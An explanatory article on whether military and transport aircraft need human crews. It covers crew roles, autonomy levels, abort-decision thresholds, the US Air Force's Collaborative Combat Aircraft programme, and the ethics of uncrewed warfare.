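# Whether Military and Transport Aircraft Need Human Crews, and How Uncrewed Aircraft Should Decide to Abort

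## What a crew does, and what it means to abort

An aircrew is the group of people who operate an aircraft in flight. For most of aviation's history, nearly every aircraft of any size carried one, and the people who wrote the rules for building, flying and arming aircraft assumed there would be a crew. Air forces are now buying jets that fly with nobody on board, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which are meant to fly with crewed fighters. Civil regulators still require two pilots on large airliners.

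Whether an aircraft needs a crew depends on what the crew does and on who or what could do it instead. One of a crew's jobs is to decide when to abort, which can mean rejecting a take-off, turning back or calling off a strike. With nobody on board, a remote operator or software has to make that decision, and somebody has to settle beforehand how cautious that operator or software should be.

### The four jobs

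A crew does up to four jobs. It flies the aircraft, deals with failures, bears the risk and the responsibility for what happens, and, on a military aircraft, decides whether to use force.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, already defines flying and command separately. Canada and Japan reproduced its definitions in ICAO's *Automation and the Changing Role of the Pilot* (2022). To pilot is "to manipulate the flight controls of an aircraft during flight time", and the pilot-in-command is the pilot "charged with the safe conduct of a flight". One person often does both, but a captain who lets the co-pilot or the autopilot fly is still in command.

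Airliners carried a flight engineer to watch the engines and systems until the 1980s, when computers made the post redundant. The rest of the crew's work in dealing with failures is harder to automate. For *Is technology replacing pilots?*, Phippen (2021) interviewed three US Air Force pilots who had flown nuclear-capable bombers. Colonel Geoffrey Steeves, a B-2 pilot, thought that technology reports what is happening in an emergency very well, but that the pilot has to judge how severe it is. Major Creighton Moorman, who flew the B-1, doubted that a computer could recommend the best course when it also had to consider weather, remaining fuel and runway conditions.

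Three pilots are a small sample with a stake in the answer, and software has improved a great deal since 2021. Still, diagnosing a fault and deciding what to do about it are different tasks, and a machine may do one well and the other badly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives a reason to expect this of older, rule-based automation, the kind in airliner autopilots. Such automation can only follow the rules its designers wrote, so it often improves reliability in predictable settings but often performs poorly in novel ones, which would include almost any emergency that nobody foresaw.

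The decision to use force is easier to separate from flying. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, a CCA built by Anduril, fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Anduril's software took in the target's track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, officials promised that the decision to release a weapon would stay exclusively with a human operator. In the same statement, General Dale White praised the aircraft's ability to run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both claims can be true only if deciding to shoot is separate from carrying out the shot, with a person making the decision and the aircraft doing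 most of the rest.

A crew also bears risk and responsibility, though it bears the risk simply by being aboard. Removing the crew eliminates that risk, but people on the ground are no safer and someone must still be responsible for the flight. Canada and Japan asked whether an aircraft operating without direct supervision would still have a pilot "in command", whom air traffic controllers would talk to, and who would be liable after an accident. Canada answered that a person must remain responsible for the safety of the flight, however automated it is. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that act partly or wholly by themselves, likewise keeps responsibility for the use of AI with the department's personnel.

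People can give up one of these jobs and keep the others. On the YFQ-44A, software does the flying while a person decides whether to fire. A drone's remote pilot still flies the aircraft, deals with failures and answers for the result, and gives up only the physical danger. The machine's work can also be divided among companies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes how two outside suppliers began flight tests of mission software in 2026 on CCA that other companies had built. Different firms may therefore have built the airframe and written the mission software, which complicates the question of who is liable when the aircraft does something wrong.

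### Crewed, optionally crewed, remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft

A crewed aircraft, such as the B-2 bomber with its two pilots, has people on board who operate it. Any aircraft with nobody on board is uncrewed, whoever or whatever controls it. Many official documents still use the older word "unmanned".

An optionally crewed aircraft can fly with or without a crew aboard. The U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) announced that in March 2026 the Army received an H-60Mx Black Hawk helicopter whose automation can handle a flight from take-off to landing. The helicopter can fly with pilots, under the supervision of a crew on the ground, or by itself. Army test pilots and engineers still had to test how well it performs alone in realistic missions, so its delivery is evidence only of a capability under test. Official terms differ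 slightly. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, define an "optionally piloted" aircraft as a crewed one that a remote pilot can also control, which leaves open whether it ever flies with nobody aboard. *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017), from the US civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, provided a separate label for aircraft intended to fly both with and without a crew aboard.

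A remotely piloted aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies or directs over a data link. ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms* lists roles for it that match those of a cockpit crew, including a remote pilot-in-command who has the same responsibility for the safety of the flight as a captain on board. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that a pilot and a sensor operator control from a ground station, is a familiar military example.

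An autonomous aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft whose software chooses its actions for some period without human input. The YFQ-44A meets this definition. On its first flight, in October 2025, an operator launched it with the press of a button and supervised while it followed its flight path and landed by itself. *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that nobody was flying it "behind the scenes with a stick and throttle". Anduril calls this "semi-autonomous". ICAO has used a much stricter definition, under which an autonomous aircraft does not allow a pilot to intervene in the flight at all. An aircraft with a supervisor who can step in would not count as autonomous under that definition, however little the supervisor does.

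These labels describe whole aircraft, which is often too coarse. The paper from Canada and Japan includes a proposed six-level scale of automation that can grade one function at a time. At Level 0 the crew does everything, including managing failures. By Level 3 the crew monitors a function instead of performing it, at Level 4 the crew may trust a system to perform the function without supervision, and at Level 5 no human is involved. An aircraft may be at Level 4 for holding its course and at Level 1 for responding to an engine fire. The scale is for civil aircraft and does not cover weapons, but the same approach works for them.

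### In the loop and on the loop

For any of these functions, a human may be "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, but the machine acts without approval. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, whether because of distraction, overload or a lost data link. The machine then holds back if it needs approval and carries on if it does not.

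The U.S. Department of Defense has its own vocabulary for weapons:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

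According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly corresponds to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. "Roughly" is the right word. A semi-autonomous weapon may decide for itself when to fire, provided that a person chose the target, so the approval can be old by the time it counts. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts had found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting them down one by one. (The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so the definitions may change.)

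The hardware also doesn't determine which category a weapon belongs to. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. But in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final choice to engage or abort, which puts that operator in the loop. The YFQ-44A combines both arrangements: Anduril describes the operator as on the loop for the flying, while the Air Force keeps a human in the loop for the weapon. Describing such an aircraft only as "under human control" omits this difference.

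### Three kinds of abort

To abort is to stop something already under way. With aircraft, that can be a flight, an attack, or the flight of a weapon already released or launched.

A flight abort means breaking off a take-off, a landing or a flight for safety. The time available may be short. A pilot rejecting a take-off, for example, must begin to stop by a set decision speed (V1). Unlike a crewed aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft can also be aborted by flight termination, in which the operator or the software deliberately crashes it somewhere safe.

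An attack abort calls off a strike, most simply before weapon release. The aircraft may be working perfectly, but there is a reason outside it to stop, such as a civilian vehicle near the target or a changed order. The tanks that scattered are another example. Under American policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

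Diverting or disabling a weapon after release also calls off an attack, but it depends on equipment in the weapon, so it makes sense to treat it separately. A weapon with no receiver, or with no means of turning away or disarming, cannot be called off after release. Others can be called off for part of their flight. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that is itself the warhead, flew it mostly by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

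Nuclear forces include the extreme cases of missions that can and cannot be aborted. A commander can recall a bomber on its way to a target, but not a ballistic missile. It is an open question which of the two a bomber without a crew would resemble. Horowitz and colleagues warned that uncrewed nuclear delivery platforms could be hacked or slip out of control, causing unintended escalation.

Each kind of abort can go wrong in two ways. A false abort is stopping when it would have been safe or right to continue, and a missed abort is continuing when it was necessary to stop. A human in the loop who fails to answer may cause a false abort, while a human on the loop who fails to act may cause a missed one. Making the machine quicker or slower to stop reduces one error but increases the other, unless the machine also gets better information.

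### The abort threshold

How quick to stop an aircraft should be depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that continuing causes harm, *C_false* the cost of a false abort and *C_missed* the cost of a missed one, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. Continuing then has an expected cost of *p* × *C_missed*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_false*, because stopping is a mistake only if no harm was coming. Stopping is the better choice when its expected cost is the lower of the two, which works out as:

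*p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_missed*)

The fraction on the right is the abort threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so any unit works as long as both costs use it. The costs in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | Cost of a false abort | Cost of a missed abort | Stop when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 1 | 99 | 1% |
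| Empty aircraft over open sea | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Empty aircraft over a crowded city | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Crewed aircraft on a more important mission | 11 | 99 | 10% |

Suppose that a warning light means a 5% chance of disaster. The crewed aircraft in the first row should stop, because the expected loss is 4.95 from continuing and only 0.95 from stopping. The empty aircraft over the sea should carry on, because its expected loss is 0.45 from continuing and still 0.95 from stopping. Neither is more careless, since both follow the same rule, but the risk to the crew lowers the chance of disaster at which the first aircraft should stop. In this sense, crewed and uncrewed aircraft can meet "the same standard" while behaving differently. Over the city, the absence of a crew may make no difference to the decision, since most of the people at risk are on the ground.

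The last row has the same 10% threshold as the empty aircraft over the sea, but for an unrelated reason. In this case the crew is at as much risk as ever, and someone has decided that the mission is worth it. An inspector who saw only the threshold could not tell the two cases apart, so inspectors need to see the costs too.

The formula assumes that stopping prevents the harm. When stopping would only reduce it, *C_missed* should include only the harm that stopping would have averted. If a disaster does 99 units of harm and a late stop still does 80, *C_missed* is 19 and the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. This is roughly why take-offs have a decision speed, past which stopping may be more dangerous than flying. Someone also has to estimate *p*, often in seconds and from poor data. For attacks, people also dispute how much harm each error does, since a false abort may leave friendly troops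 under fire. The U.S. Department of Defense at least rules out a threshold of zero by specifying that minimizing failures does not mean reaching the "lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Civil aviation already uses a more elaborate version of this calculation. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers tuned its rules by hand over many years. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers?* (2025), James Kuchar, who helps run the laboratory's air traffic control research, described TCAS as safe but prone to false alarms when planes fly close together, which they now do more often than when it was designed.

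The designers of its successor, ACAS X, instead assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains. They then modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of the possible situations, the available actions, the chances of moving from one situation to the next, and the penalty for each outcome. This produced a table of the penalties for every available manoeuvre, given the current positions and movements of the two aircraft, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. Unlike the simple formula, this method allows for waiting a moment to see what the other aircraft does. It also allows for pilots who are slow to respond.

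*Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) lists versions of ACAS X for airliners (Xa), large uncrewed aircraft (Xu) and small uncrewed aircraft (sXu), all built on the same modelling approach. Xu also has an extra layer of alerts to help remotely piloted or autonomous aircraft keep well clear of other traffic. Engineers therefore already adapt one method to different aircraft, but that doesn't justify treating a collision as less serious when one of the aircraft has nobody aboard, because the other may be an airliner.

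## Combat aircraft without a pilot on board

Removing the pilot from a combat jet lifts a limit on how hard it can turn and saves the weight of a cockpit. It also avoids risking a person who took years to train. But the aircraft loses the only decision-maker whom an enemy cannot cut off by jamming a radio. How worthwhile this is depends on how much of the pilot's work software can do alone.

### Turning, endurance and weight

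In a hard turn, blood drains from a pilot's head. Engineers measure the load in multiples of gravity, or g, and a trained pilot in a pressure suit can stand about 9 g for a short time. Higher loads allow tighter turns. For an aircraft in a level turn at speed *v* and load *n*, the radius is:

*r* = *v*² / (*g* × √(*n*² − 1))

At 250 metres per second, an aircraft pulling 9 *g* (nine times the acceleration due to gravity) turns with a radius of about 710 metres. At 12 *g* the radius is about 530 metres, a quarter less.

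Designers have so far made little use of an uncrewed aircraft's freedom to turn harder than a pilot could tolerate. An aircraft that can pull 12 g needs a stronger frame and enough wing and thrust to sustain the turn, which adds back some of the weight and cost saved by removing the pilot. It would still be vulnerable to air-to-air missiles, which can pull 30 g or more. General Atomics, which builds one of the two CCA designs, based its bid on an experimental aircraft that emphasised endurance over speed and manoeuvrability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025).

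Endurance is the more useful gain. At the Air & Space Forces Association panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen pointed out that an autonomous aircraft needs no food, rest or practice flights. Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how to use CCAs. He expected them to be valuable mainly for the pace of operations they could sustain. Fuel still limits each flight, and a CCA directed by a fighter pilot can outlast that pilot only if someone else takes over directing it.

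An aircraft without a pilot on board needs no canopy, ejection seat, oxygen supply or cockpit displays. Removing them saves more than their own weight, because a lighter aircraft needs less structure and fuel. But the designer has to find room, power and cooling for the computers and radios that replace the pilot.

### What it costs

The Air Force aimed to buy each CCA for roughly $30 million, about a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The actual price is classified. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in June 2026 that it was below the target, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026).

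The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying CCAs in 2027, which would pay for about 33 aircraft at $30 million each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* estimated around 40 if the price fell below $25 million, but noted that the request also covers initial spare parts.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink has since implied a larger discount. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*, reported his estimates for the Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), a smaller uncrewed aircraft for reconnaissance and strikes. He expects an MMA to cost about half as much as a CCA and a tenth as much as a fifth-generation fighter (a stealthy type such as the F-22 or F-35). A CCA would then cost about a fifth as much as the fighter. CCAs may have become much cheaper than planned, or Meink may have been rounding or counting different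 costs.

The missing cockpit probably explains only a small part of the discount. A CCA is a much smaller aircraft than an F-35, and three of them would not do the work of three F-35s. Because no pilot is on board, the Air Force can accept an aircraft that is easier to shoot down, and such an aircraft is cheaper to build.

CCAs should also cost less to maintain. Fighter pilots have to fly regularly to stay proficient, which wears out aircraft in peacetime. The Congressional Research Service noted that Air Force officials expect people to train with CCAs mostly in simulation, so the aircraft would fly less and need less maintenance.

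Pilots are scarce as well as expensive. In fiscal year 2024 the Air Force was 1,900 pilots short of the 19,136 it needed, and it had not met its goal of training about 1,500 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026) attributed the growth of the CCA programme partly to this shortage. But CCAs will not reduce the number of pilots the Air Force needs if it also carries out its plan to expand its crewed fighter fleet from 1,098 aircraft in May 2026 to 1,558 by 2035.

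Some of the savings return as other costs:

- **Development.** The Air Force requested $1.4 billion for research, development and testing of CCAs in 2027, which is more than it requested for buying them.
- **Links and controls.** Each F-22 that is to direct CCAs needs a kit. TWZ, a defence news site, quotes a budget document that lists tablets, cables and associated materials. The Air Force is also paying for a portable ground control system, and Air Force Materiel Command evaluated prototypes in August 2026.
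- **Software.** The Air Force licenses the software that carries out missions separately from the aircraft, and expects to keep updating it.
- **People on the ground.** Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, lists mission planning, tools for reviewing flights, maintenance and training as parts of the new weapon system. Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, also describes early work on "autonomous fighter squadrons", which would need staff of their own.

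The operator also has to store hundreds of aircraft that seldom fly, and move them to a war. Comparing purchase prices leaves out most of these costs, so "a third of an F-35" is a poor guide to what a CCA costs over its whole life.

### Being willing to lose the aircraft

A commander can send a CCA where it would be reckless to send a person. Suppose a mission carries a 10% chance that the aircraft is shot down. The expected loss is $3 million for a $30 million CCA and $9 million for an F-35 at three times the price. With the F-35, there is also a 10% chance that the pilot dies or has to eject over enemy territory.

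Cheaper aircraft also force the enemy to choose what to shoot at. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, argued in 2023 that CCAs would fill the sky with targets, and that an adversary would have to consider firing a missile at each one. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States could not replace lost fighters fast enough in a war with China. They therefore wanted more CCAs than the 100 then planned by 2029, as Defense Daily's *CSIS Study Backs Steeper CCA Ramp Than USAF Plans* reported.

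Even so, an air force with a few hundred $30 million aircraft cannot expend them like ammunition. The US Air Force is buying cheap cruise missiles for that purpose, nearly 28,000 of them over five years according to DefenseScoop. Commanders can accept losing some CCAs but will want most of them back.

### What the air-combat trials tested

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams wrote software to fly simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, by a small company, Heron Systems, then won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset.

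Heron had trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, over a vast number of simulated fights. The set-up favoured the software. The simulator gave it the exact position and movement of its opponent at every moment, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. The fights were one against one, with guns only. The program also scored often in head-on attacks, which Air Force training rules restrict because of the danger of collision. The contest was good evidence that software could aim and manoeuvre more precisely than a skilled person, but it did not test whether software could find an enemy or tell it from a friend.

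DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

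Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. DARPA said that they never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. The flights therefore support the claim that software trained by machine learning can safely fly close to another aircraft within limits that people have set, but they are not public evidence that it fights better than a pilot.

The Air Force has since converted more F-16s for a programme called VENOM. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that flights to check the modified aircraft began in June 2026, and that an AI agent took control in the air a month later. A pilot stayed in the cockpit to monitor it. A safety pilot lets engineers try software that they would not yet trust in an empty aircraft, but when the pilot catches a failure, the trial can't show what would have happened otherwise.

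Most modern air combat is unlike a dogfight because fighters carry missiles that can hit targets well beyond the pilot's sight. A trial in late 2026 came closer to this kind of combat. According to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026), CCAs flying with Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the company behind the AlphaDogfight winner, in 2021.

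Testing moved from simulators to crewed test aircraft to uncrewed jets in six years, and each step was more realistic than the one before. The public results still don't include tests against a capable opponent who is free to jam the link, feed the sensors false information and do things the software was not prepared for.

### How a fighter pilot controls a CCA

A CCA carries two separate sets of software. Flight software handles take-off, landing, following a flight path and the other functions that keep the aircraft flying safely. Mission software decides how to carry out a task. For instance, if a pilot gives the aircraft only a destination, mission software can plan a route around a no-fly zone. In the Air & Space Forces Association panel, Helfrich described mission software as supplying what a pilot would normally contribute in combat.

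A person gives the CCA its orders. During trials with an F-22, the pilot tapped commands into a tablet, which sent them over a data link to the CCA's mission software. The CCA reported back so the pilot could check that it was carrying out the commands as intended.

| Level | What it decides | Where | Does it need the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software | How to fly safely and stay on course | On the aircraft | No |
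| Mission software | How to carry out an assigned task | On the aircraft | Only to receive tasks and report |
| Fighter pilot or ground operator | Which task to carry out, and whether to fire | In another aircraft or on the ground | Yes |

The division lets the Air Force change tactics without touching the software that keeps the aircraft from crashing. The government owns the standard that connects the mission software to the flight software, so any company's mission software should run on any company's aircraft. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A, Anduril's CCA, switched mid-flight from Shield AI's mission software to a second program. Jensen hoped that crews could eventually complain about some behaviour after a flight and have a corrected version the next morning, though he thought that might be "a little ways off".

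Fast updates have a drawback that the panel did not discuss at length. Each new version may behave differently in a situation that the old one handled well, so the hours pilots spent learning to trust the old one may be of little use. Keeping the flight software separate protects against some failures, but not against a bad tactical decision that the aircraft carries out while flying safely.

The Air Force practised with stand-ins before it used real CCAs. In May 2026, General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled its MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet, through a satellite data link (Seck, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, 2026). Meanwhile, Collins Aerospace's mission software had flown a YFQ-42A, General Atomics's CCA, for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it commands (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI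 to Build Autonomy Software*, 2026).

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, noted that crewed fighters had flown beside both types of CCA during the summer but had not controlled them. This time the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives", including simulated combat tasks, and the aircraft's software carried them out. The pilot directed only one CCA, and the Air Force did not say what the aircraft would have done if it had lost the link.

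The F-22 has only one seat, so how much its pilot can manage is a serious constraint. Jensen said that the mental burden of directing other aircraft was quite high, but expected it to fall as the software improved. There is some sign that the burden falls, since Helfrich recalled that the first pilots to work with CCAs wanted to see and control everything but asked for less information as they grew more comfortable. That comfort is only as well founded as their experience, much of which came from simulators. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary until January 2025, argued that trust has to build up over time through simulations and exercises.

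Pilots flying alongside autonomous aircraft also have to trust them. Jensen gave the example of a strike with 150 aircraft, in which every pilot must be confident that the autonomous ones will stay at their assigned altitudes, including on the way home.

### Buying a thousand

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs, General Atomics's FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (the "Y" in the earlier names marks a prototype). The awards came four months early, two months after a YFQ-42A crashed. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the Air Force announced a plan to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, and about 1,000 eventually.

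Six companies are still competing to supply the mission software and may sell it to the programme over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, received money to get theirs ready quickly. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. The Air Force committed itself to building the aircraft about a year before it expects to pick the software that will do the pilot's tactical work. That risk is acceptable if the aircraft really can run any of the competing software.

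In September 2026 Meink set a more ambitious target, which Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* summarised as 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032. The total combines at least 500 CCAs with 500 MMAs, which are eventually to replace the MQ-9 Reaper. It is easily confused with the older plan for 1,000 CCAs, which began as a planning assumption of two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters and has no public date.

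The 2032 goal will be hard to reach. If the Air Force has about 150 CCAs at the end of 2030, it would need some 350 more within two years, or 175 a year. The 2027 request would buy around 40. Production of a new aircraft normally starts slowly and speeds up, but the goal depends on budgets that Congress has not yet passed.

Congress has also not accepted CCAs as substitutes for fighters. US law requires the Air Force to keep a minimum number of fighters, defined as aircraft with one or two crew members. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House and Senate committee versions of the 2027 defence bill would both continue to exclude CCAs from the count. Some analysts want a different measure, given what uncrewed aircraft have done in Ukraine and Iran.

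### Other countries' aircraft

Turkey and Australia hit real targets with uncrewed jets before the YFQ-44A fired at a simulated one. In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar announced that its Kızılelma fighter had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. In December an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120, the type of missile the YFQ-44A later fired. The Ghost Bat was working with a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft, much like the American arrangement. Target drones don't fight back, so these tests checked only whether the aircraft, sensors and missile work together.

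China showed several uncrewed jets at a military parade in September 2025, some of them apparently meant for air combat. Its state media have also shown the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed attack aircraft, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. This suggests that China is also pursuing mixed formations, but a parade provides almost no evidence of how good the software is. The Netherlands has chosen to join the American programme and agreed with the U.S. Air Force in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs.

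### The case for keeping pilots

Elon Musk wrote in November 2024 that crewed fighters were obsolete in the age of drones. The US Air Force disagrees, describing CCAs as an addition to crewed fighters and developing a new crewed fighter, the F-47. Supporters of keeping pilots argue that uncrewed aircraft may not cope when an enemy interferes with the link or the sensors, or when the situation is unclear. Supporters of uncrewed aircraft reply that onboard software makes the link much less important, which answers some of these objections better than others.

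A jammer blocks a radio signal by transmitting noise over it. This is a serious problem for a remotely piloted aircraft, because its operator needs the link to do almost anything. It is a much smaller problem for a CCA, which carries its flight and mission software on board. Shield AI says its software can respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention". This is a supplier's claim about its own product, but the trials show that such aircraft can fly and manoeuvre without a person steering them.

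An enemy also needs much more jamming power to cut a CCA off from a nearby F-22 than from a distant ground station, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A signal sent from 20 kilometres away arrives 100 times as strong as one sent with the same power from 200 kilometres away. However, the F-22 relies on stealth, and transmitting to the CCA may help an enemy find it.

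Jamming can still keep a CCA from receiving any decision that the Air Force reserves for a person, above all whether to fire. An enemy may therefore be able to stop the aircraft from shooting even if it can still fly. The Air Force could let the software decide when jamming cuts the link, but it would then give up human control of weapons in those cases.

More autonomy can make an aircraft easier to deceive. Without a person to interpret its sensor data, the aircraft has to rely on its sensors and on what its software learned in training, and an enemy can attack both. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011 and claimed to have misled it with false navigation signals. American officials disputed the claim, but others have since shown in tests that such signals can mislead a drone.

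Software that recognises objects has its own weaknesses. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, has recounted a DARPA test in which engineers trained a system to detect approaching Marines by watching them walk about. The Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a tree, and the system detected none of them. A person would have noticed the moving box. The test involved a ground sensor, and today's software is much better, but an enemy will keep looking for new ways to fool it.

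Misleading radar data can fool a pilot as easily as it fools software, but a pilot also has eyesight and general knowledge that do not depend on the radar. Pilots also differ from one another, so two may react differently to the same trick, whereas a trick that works on one CCA may work on every CCA with the same software until someone fixes the software.

**Ambiguous situations.** An aircraft on an unexpected course might be an enemy bomber or an airliner in trouble. When Horowitz and colleagues warned about novel settings, they were discussing software that follows fixed rules. Newer software may cope better, but its designers cannot test it on situations nobody has thought of.

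Making the CCA less dependent on the link does not answer this objection, because the software should refer doubtful cases to a person. If an enemy has jammed the link, the software cannot do this, and the CCA must either act despite the doubt or hold back. Holding back is often acceptable because the CCA has no crew to endanger, but it leaves others exposed if the CCA was supposed to protect them.

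A pilot on the spot can notice that an order no longer makes sense. Major Moorman's doubt about relying on computers in an emergency was a version of this argument. The CCA programme addresses this by keeping a pilot nearby, in another cockpit. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's warfare centre, pictured several types of CCA doing different jobs alongside crewed aircraft.

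This seems the most convincing answer, but the pilot's attention limits it. A pilot flying an F-22 in combat is already busy and may have the least time for a CCA when it most needs an order. Planners assumed two CCAs per fighter, but so far the Air Force has shown an F-22 pilot directing only one, in a test where neither aircraft was under fire.

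## Risk to aircrew, the decision to use force, and responsibility

A pilot who flies beside CCAs can judge a doubtful situation on the spot, but the enemy can shoot that pilot down. Some philosophers argue that a commander who could do the job without a crew has no right to send one. Critics reply that political leaders will use force more readily when none of their own people can die, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible for the result if software chooses the target.

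### The duty to avoid unnecessary risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former US Air Force officer, made the best-known case for uncrewed aircraft in a 2010 article, "Moral Predators". It runs roughly as follows:

1. A commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser calls this the principle of unnecessary risk.
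2. Flying a crewed aircraft in combat exposes the crew to such a risk. Flying an uncrewed one from a distance does not.
3. For some missions, an uncrewed aircraft can do the job without a significant loss of capability.
4. For those missions, a military acting justly therefore ought to use the uncrewed aircraft.

Strawser compares this to bomb disposal. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a soldier can, an officer who sends the soldier anyway needs to explain why. The principle applies only when other things are equal, so it would not favour a drone that killed more bystanders than a crewed aircraft would. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes a passage in which Strawser places drones in a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

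The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, suggests that the second premise understates the danger, because a downed crew also puts its rescuers at risk. In April, Iran shot down an F-15E with two people aboard. *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran* (Vergun, 2026) reports that a force of 21 aircraft recovered the pilot under heavy fire. The search for the weapons officer involved 155 aircraft, many of them used to mislead the Iranians about the officer's location. *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (Ynet, 2026) reports that 92 troops went in for that rescue. US forces also destroyed several of their own aircraft during the rescue operations. Nobody would have mounted a rescue on this scale for an uncrewed aircraft, except perhaps to keep secret equipment out of enemy hands.

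One objection is that the duty depends on whether the cause is just. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) argued that an obligation to keep soldiers out of danger is less compelling when they are following orders to achieve an unjust objective. Strawser had already limited the claim to just actions, and the Foreign Policy Association's *The morality and effectiveness of US drone policy* quotes Strawser saying the argument was not a defence of American drone policy. But governments nearly always believe that their own wars are just, so an air force will treat the duty as applying whether or not it does.

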